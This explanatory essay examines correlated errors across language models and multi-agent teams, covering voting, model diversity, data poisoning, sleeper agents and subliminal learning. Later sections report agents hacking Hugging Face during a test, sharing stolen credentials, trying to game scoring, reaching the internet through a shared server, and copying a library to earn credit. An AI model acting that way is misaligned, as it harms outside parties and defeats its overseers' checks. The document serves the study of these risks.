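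Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses all the questions and takes account of each model's confidence. A model assigns a probability to every option. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Then

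similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions should agree on 52% of them by chance: 49% where both are right and 3% where both pick the same wrong option. If they agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.5. (The measure can go wrong when models hesitate. On yes-or-no questions, two identical models that always give each answer a probability of one half would score 0.)

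Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

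### Panels that fail as a whole

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The nine models count as about 2.2 effective votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the majority did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

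All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli's counts imply that the judges all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in all, so a user who assumed that unanimous labels were correct would have been wrong on 9% of them.

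In a newer and larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, Chen found that every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, an all-fail rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A Gaussian copula fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%, or about eight problems. The difference of nine or ten problems agrees in direction with Chen's theory that pairwise figures underestimate joint failure, but 17 shared failures are too few to establish by how much.

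An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the excess at 32 times the prediction. The copula requires the correlation between the hidden continuous variables that produce the errors, but Chen had supplied the lower correlation between the errors themselves, recorded as 0s and 1s.

The all-fail rate also depends on the question format. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 models got wrong. When models wrote their own answers to questions from the same set, all of them failed on 10 of 79. Luck explains part of the difference, because 52 models guessing independently among four options would all be wrong only about once in three million questions. A low all-fail rate on a multiple-choice test therefore does not mean that some model knew the answer. However, five language models graded the written answers, and they could have marked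 some correct ones wrong because of an error they shared.

### Hard questions, tempting options and faulty answer keys

The figures so far do not establish that shared training data causes shared errors, because some questions can lead even models with unrelated training to make the same errors. Shared data is still a plausible cause, since developers train on much of the same text and some train on other models' output.

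Language models tend to fail together on hard questions for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs. They also tend to give the same wrong answer when one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose that models which get a question wrong independently choose one particular wrong option three times in four, and otherwise pick one of the other two at random. Any two of them will then agree on 59% of their joint errors, which is about the average on Helm.

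Faulty answer keys can also explain why agreement rises with accuracy. Suppose that 2% of four-option questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, and that two models err independently and spread their real errors evenly over the wrong options. When both models give the right answer to a question with a faulty key, the key marks them both wrong for the same answer.

| Real error rate of each model | Agreement when both count as wrong | Similarity on Goel and colleagues' measure |
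|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 46% | 0.06 |
| 5% | 87% | 0.26 |

As models improve, faulty questions make up more of their apparent errors. Neither Kim and colleagues' baseline nor Goel and colleagues' allows for any of these three causes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder than others and that some wrong answers are closer to correct. Goel and colleagues checked difficulty separately, found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend with capability.

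Reading the questions that every model fails is a simple way to check whether the fault lies in the models or the questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and there were five questions that every model got wrong. The researchers traced one of these failures to a document that the models had never received, one to ambiguity and one to a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was of the "both" or "none" kind, which the models tended to avoid. Only these last two failures seem to reflect a habit that the models share. Another question, which all but one model got wrong, had a self-contradictory option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

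Kohli tested whether the judges made the same errors because some items are harder for people. A hundred annotators had labelled each item, and Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which the annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.39 to 0.06, which would make the nine judges worth about six votes instead of 2.2. Difficulty, as people experience it, therefore explains little of the dependence. Some counted errors may be disputable, because the answer key is the majority label and a judge who sides with 45 annotators against 55 is marked wrong. But on the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", although contradictions made up only a sixth of the dataset, and a few disputed labels would not produce such a bias.

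Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a baseline that includes difficulty. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and Kim and colleagues'.) They used a standard model from educational testing:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result to a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option has its own dᵢ. A question with a faulty answer key would look much like one with a very tempting wrong option. Jo and colleagues found that the correlation left unexplained by this baseline was far smaller than in the earlier studies, and slightly negative for some pairs of models.

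This does not show that the models err independently, because Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model shares a misconception, the method treats the question as hard. When they fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated, but correlation among them appeared as other companies' models were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of joint errors without dependence between models. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent once difficulty was included or too alike for the method to detect their dependence. On the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that followed their contributors, families and development methods, not accuracy or subject, so shared origin does seem to matter there.

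The cause of a shared error makes no difference to a majority vote, because the result is just as wrong when models fail on a hard question as when they fail because of shared training. It matters when choosing which models to buy, since a model from another developer may avoid a mistake that comes from one company's training data, but probably not one that comes from a misleading question.

### Models from the same family and from different ones

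Comparing pairs of models that answered the same questions is a better test of the effect of shared origin, because hard questions and incorrect answer keys affect every pair. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Among 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on an easier mix of questions. On harder questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

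These differences are much smaller than the overall level of shared error, so most shared error is common to models from all developers. It may come from the questions or from training data that all developers use, and comparing model families cannot separate these two causes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated what a change of family is worth when one model checks another. They studied 15 models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. For the main comparison they did not use the models' written answers. They trained a probe for each model, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether a claim is true. If two probes accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

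P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both models would err if their errors were independent, so it does not depend on ρ. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both models accept 0.04 + 0.0576, or about 9.8%, of false claims.

| Change | False claims both accept |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| Partner from another family, ρ = 0.26 | 8.2% |
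| The same, but the new partner accepts 25% of false claims | 9.5% |
| Same family, but both models accept only 15% | 6.8% |

A slightly worse partner model cancels most of the gain from diversity. Using better models from the same family would help more than switching to a different family.

Joint acceptance was similar for pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. With one type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so a buyer would learn far more from testing the actual pair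 on relevant claims than from knowing who developed the models.

Faulty labels do not explain all of this correlation. On a dataset of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors, the probes' errors still had a correlation of 0.36. Training all the probes on the same examples can also add a little. Training the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by 0.04 for one type of probe and did not change it for the other.

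Gorbett and colleagues can also prove some shared errors without an answer key. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. When a typical pair of models answered yes or no on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims both accepted were false, and this check could prove error rates of 2% to 11%. It misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

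### Choosing models for diversity

A different model is not useful if it is much worse. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, and on the harder questions the majority vote scored an average of ten percentage points below the group's best member. In Manrique and colleagues' test, a vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 had erred independently at the same average rate, their majority would have been right on about 98%.

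Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, treat the choice of which models to combine as a problem in information theory. They prove that if models err independently, the best group consists of the most accurate ones. If errors are correlated, the value of another model depends on what it adds to those already chosen. Their method uses questions with known answers to select models one at a time, each time adding the model that contributes the most new information about the right answer. On three datasets, it did better than picking the most accurate models.

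Turkmen and colleagues also show that correlated errors limit how accurate a combination of models can be. If every model is right 80% of the time and the hidden variables behind their errors have a correlation of 0.25, even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, will be wrong 4.6% of the time.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, choose models without any graded answers. They compare how two models write, using ordinary file compression. A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. If the compressed sizes are C(x) and C(y), and C(xy) is the size of the two texts joined and then compressed, the distance is

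(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

If the texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. It is near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for texts with nothing in common.

A text's length and characters also affect this distance. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffle each text's bytes at random, which keeps the length and characters but destroys the order, and measure the distance again. They remove the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts predict. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text.

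Tieman and Markou compared how differently 38 models wrote when answering 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Because some wrong options tempt many models, they estimated how often each pair would agree by chance from the wrong answers of the other 36. Pairs that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answer less often, even after allowing for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The association was modest. The average rank correlation was −0.22, and it weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning.

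They then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for equally accurate groups. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. The 95% interval for the reduction in wrong answers is 0.35 to 2.17 per 100 questions.

This is a reduction of about a tenth, close to the drop from 9.8% to 8.9% that Gorbett and colleagues found with one type of probe. The two studies' results therefore differ less in how much diversity helps than in how to get it. Choosing models by family name gave a benefit that disappeared with another probe, while choosing them by how they write reduced wrong answers on average over ten benchmarks, at equal accuracy. The benefit also depended on the voting rule. When four of the five models had to agree,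 the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

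## Many agents on one model or training pipeline

Combining models from different developers brings at least some variety, but many operators run a whole team of AI agents on one model. These agents share the same weights (the numbers that training produced), and with them everything the model learned from its data. They usually share tools and many of their instructions too. They can still differ in the roles the operator gives them, the information they have received, and their random choices between likely next words.

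### Repeated answers from one model

Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs fits copies of one AI model almost exactly. If a user asks the AI model the same question x many times, with the same instructions, each answer is an independent draw with the same error probability θ(x), which already includes the effect of everything the copies have in common.

As with programs, voting therefore removes slips that the model makes less than half the time and entrenches more frequent errors. Suppose two models each give 20% wrong answers. The first has a 20% chance of error on every question, and a vote among five samples lowers its error rate to 5.8%. The second is wrong 90% of the time on a fifth of the questions and 2.5% of the time on the rest. Five samples lower its error rate only to 19.8%. (If a question has many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than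 half the votes. An error is then entrenched only if one wrong answer is more common than the right one.)

Real models can behave more like the second. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), a vote among five copies of the model Qwen-32B raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 89.0% to 91.2%. Accuracy would have risen to about 99% if all the questions had been equally hard. On two other tests, voting raised accuracy by 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points.

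Giving agents different roles or contexts can change which questions are hard for them. An agent told to look for mistakes may catch one that it would have made as the writer, but a role can't supply a fact that is missing from the model's weights.

### One input that misleads every agent

A protocol that tolerates f faulty agents gives no guarantee if one input misleads more than f of them. Suppose seven agents run on one model and the protocol tolerates two faulty ones. One document in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction, which misleads each agent half the time, so each agent goes wrong on one document in 2,000. If the agents failed independently, three or more would go wrong on about four documents in a billion. But a hostile document misleads at least three of the seven 77% of the time, so three or more go wrong on 773 documents in a million.

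Random sampling gives some protection if the instruction seldom works. If it misleads each agent only a tenth of the time, the number of misled agents exceeds the limit in 2.6% of the cases where the instruction appears. But an attacker with access to the same model can keep revising the text until it works more often. For inputs like these, all copies of a model belong in one fail-prone set.

Changing the model does not always stop such an attack. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed hostile inputs on small open models and found that they often worked on commercial ones too. The success rate varied greatly between developers' models, so switching to a different model may help, but an operator has to test whether it does.

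### Models tuned from the same base

Developers often make several specialised models by fine-tuning one base model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). The new models start with the base model's faults, and further training may not remove them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave in response to a certain trigger and found that this behaviour could survive later safety training.

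Related models can also pass traits to each other through data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, without the instruction about cats.
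4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when teacher and student had the same base model, and offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change d to those weights gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs change with the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement and d is η|Jd|², which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. The argument doesn't apply if the two models start from different weights.

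*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much each shared property matters, using small models from the Pythia family, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. It counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase in those students' probability of naming the animal.

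| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

No shared property was necessary for transfer, but it was far stronger between copies of one model than in any other case. Among OLMo models, sharing the starting weights made no clear difference once the training text differed. Filtering for suspicious words would not have helped in these experiments. When Tang and colleagues replaced the Pythia teachers' numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained.

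Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of that model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. These findings are compatible, because an effect of a few percentage points is easy to miss.

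It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. The effect also depended on the instructions. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. "Artifact" is probably too strong, since Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also found transfer in eight further kinds of task, though its strength varied from almost 100% to nothing. It also presents a method that prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance.

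### Training data from one supplier

A preference can pass between unrelated models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write short, apparently harmless answers while following a hidden instruction to favour a person, country or religion. They removed every answer that revealed the preference, then trained other models on the rest. With data from Google's Gemma 3, a Qwen model named Ronald Reagan in 96% of its answers to questions about its favourites, a Llama model in 74%, and a newer Gemma model in only 6%. Being closely related to the model that wrote the answers therefore did not explain a model's susceptibility. Models trained on clean data never named Reagan.

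None of the 11 filters and other data defences that Draganov and colleagues tried removed the preference reliably, even when another model rewrote every answer. Inspecting the finished models sometimes revealed the preference. In the main experiments, all the training answers came from the biased model, and the effect depended on their share of the data, so a small number of them in a large clean dataset should have less effect. Still, two developers who buy data from one supplier could end up with the same hidden preference in models that share no weights.

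### Teams on one model and on several

In *Multi-agent decision making*, a vote among three different models scored 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points higher than a vote among five copies of Qwen-32B. On the 272-question medical exam, the difference was six answers. The gain may also come from one of the other models being better than Qwen.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) rules out this second explanation on a formal logic test by comparing mixed teams with teams of copies of the best single model. Although the copies had varied instructions, the mixed teams always did better with four or more agents, by up to 14 points with eight agents.

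Other tests favour using the strongest model. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams with five agents on each of two models did worse than a team of the same size on the better model in six of eight comparisons. In the worst case, Qwen and Llama agents debating each other got 33.7% of hard arithmetic problems right, while Qwen agents alone got 58.8%. Across the 230 mixed teams in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), accuracy rose with the strength of the members. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, three middling ones 87.0% and three weak ones 75.6%. But some weak and middling teams beat their best member by ten points or more on knowledge questions.

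*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also reports that debate in a mixed team did no better than a simple vote among nine answers from the same models. Both groups were equally mixed, so this result is evidence against debate but not against mixing models.

The theory of correlated votes explains why results differ. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) separates the error correlation between agents on the same model, ρw, from that between agents on different models, ρb. If n agents divide equally into groups of m per model, the formula for the effective number of votes becomes

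n / (1 + (m − 1)ρw + (n − m)ρb).

Suppose ρw = 0.6 and ρb = 0.4. Nine agents on one model then count as 1.6 votes, nine agents on three models as 2.0, and nine agents on nine models as 2.1. Most of the gain comes from the first few models. But the formula doesn't account for accuracy, and a model that tends towards the wrong answer can lower a team's accuracy by more than its independence raises it. *Think More or Read More?* therefore keeps a team on one good model as an option.

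If one model is usually the best, most operators will choose it, and whole industries may come to depend on it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from the same pool of applicants and can use an algorithm that ranks the applicants more accurately than any one firm does. If all the firms use it, they may together hire worse people than if each had relied on its own judgement, because the second firm to choose takes the next name on the same ranking, with the same mistakes, instead of getting a fresh opinion. Each firm can have a good reason to use the algorithm even when all of them would gain from more variety.

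### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tieman and Markou cite it when they warn that "near-identical agents can fail as one". First-hand accounts of the incident support part of that description.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was meant to work in isolation, but all of them could download software from the same internal server, and some found that they could leave messages for each other there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

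About 95% of the agents in the attack ran one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The near-unanimity suggests a shared disposition, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces part of it to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards during training by breaking into parts of their environment or improvising ways to communicate, which reinforced the behaviour. Some agents also arrived at the same idea separately. For example, two invented personal mailboxes on the message board about five hours apart, apparently without knowing of each other.

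But the agents' failures in this attack were not independent. One agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board, and others used them. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. Most of the agents that followed would probably never have attacked the company alone, so the attack was largely a cascade among agents that were inclined to join in.

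The 90% figure also describes a selected group, because most of the agents OpenAI started never appeared on the board. Those that did were usually stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. The agents were therefore in a similar situation, in addition to running on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in, but they came from the same developer. Nobody has put agents from several developers in this situation, so the incident does not establish how much a mixed population would have helped.

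### The case for one model

Copies of a model share its good behaviour too. If a model reliably refuses a dangerous request, every copy does so under the same conditions. Testers can also run all their tests on that one model. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. If they divide the tests equally among three models and see no failures, they can only be 95% confident that each model's rate is below 0.3%.

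Whether that is worth the loss of diversity depends on how much harm a single agent can do. Suppose every model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, independently of the others. If five agents are copies of one model, there is a 5% chance that all of them are flawed. If they run on five different models, there is a 23% chance that at least one is flawed, but only a 0.12% chance that three or more are. The copies are therefore safer when any one agent could leak a company's secrets, while the different models are safer when an action needs a majority vote.

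Mixed teams may also coordinate less well. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed teams coordinated worse than the same models did when playing with copies of themselves, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most of the mixed teams did better on the parts of the game that needed no coordination.

Finally, one repair can be applied to every copy. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. In early experiments, it also found that the instructions and software of its coding product reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99% compared with the research setting. An operator can give such instructions to all copies at once, but it needs a complete list of them. Four days after the 25 July stop, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family.

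### Reducing what a team shares

A model from another training pipeline is most useful as a reviewer, because a reviewer does not have to coordinate with the team of agents. Wijk and colleagues had so many records that they needed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to help read them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face investigated with GLM 5.2, an open model from a different developer, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A reviewer from another pipeline can still share errors with the team, especially if its developer bought the same training data.

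Giving agents separate information reduces shared failures even when they all run on one model. If each agent reads a different source, a hostile document reaches only one of them. Agents should also answer before they see each other's answers, since otherwise one mistake can spread. Separation reduces accuracy somewhat when the answer depends on combining the sources, and it doesn't prevent failures caused by an error in the shared weights.

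Yang and colleagues tested a method that compares agents' reasoning where they disagree. It raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average over a majority vote. They trained the model that makes the comparison on cases where the more popular answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply choose the more popular answer. If all the agents make the same mistake in the same way, the method has nothing to compare.

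Tests, proof checkers and access controls do not share a model's training, so they can catch an error that every copy makes. A proof checker rejects an invalid step however many agents vote for it. But a test covers only some inputs, and a proof covers only what its specification states. Agents may also attack the check. During training, one of OpenAI's agents had to recreate a software library from its behaviour alone. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit.

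A check on the agents has to be out of their reach, and several checks should not all depend on one component. OpenAI had placed each agent in its own sandbox, but the sandboxes all relied on the same download server, and for a time many used the same password for it. A flaw in that server gave agents a way to reach the internet.
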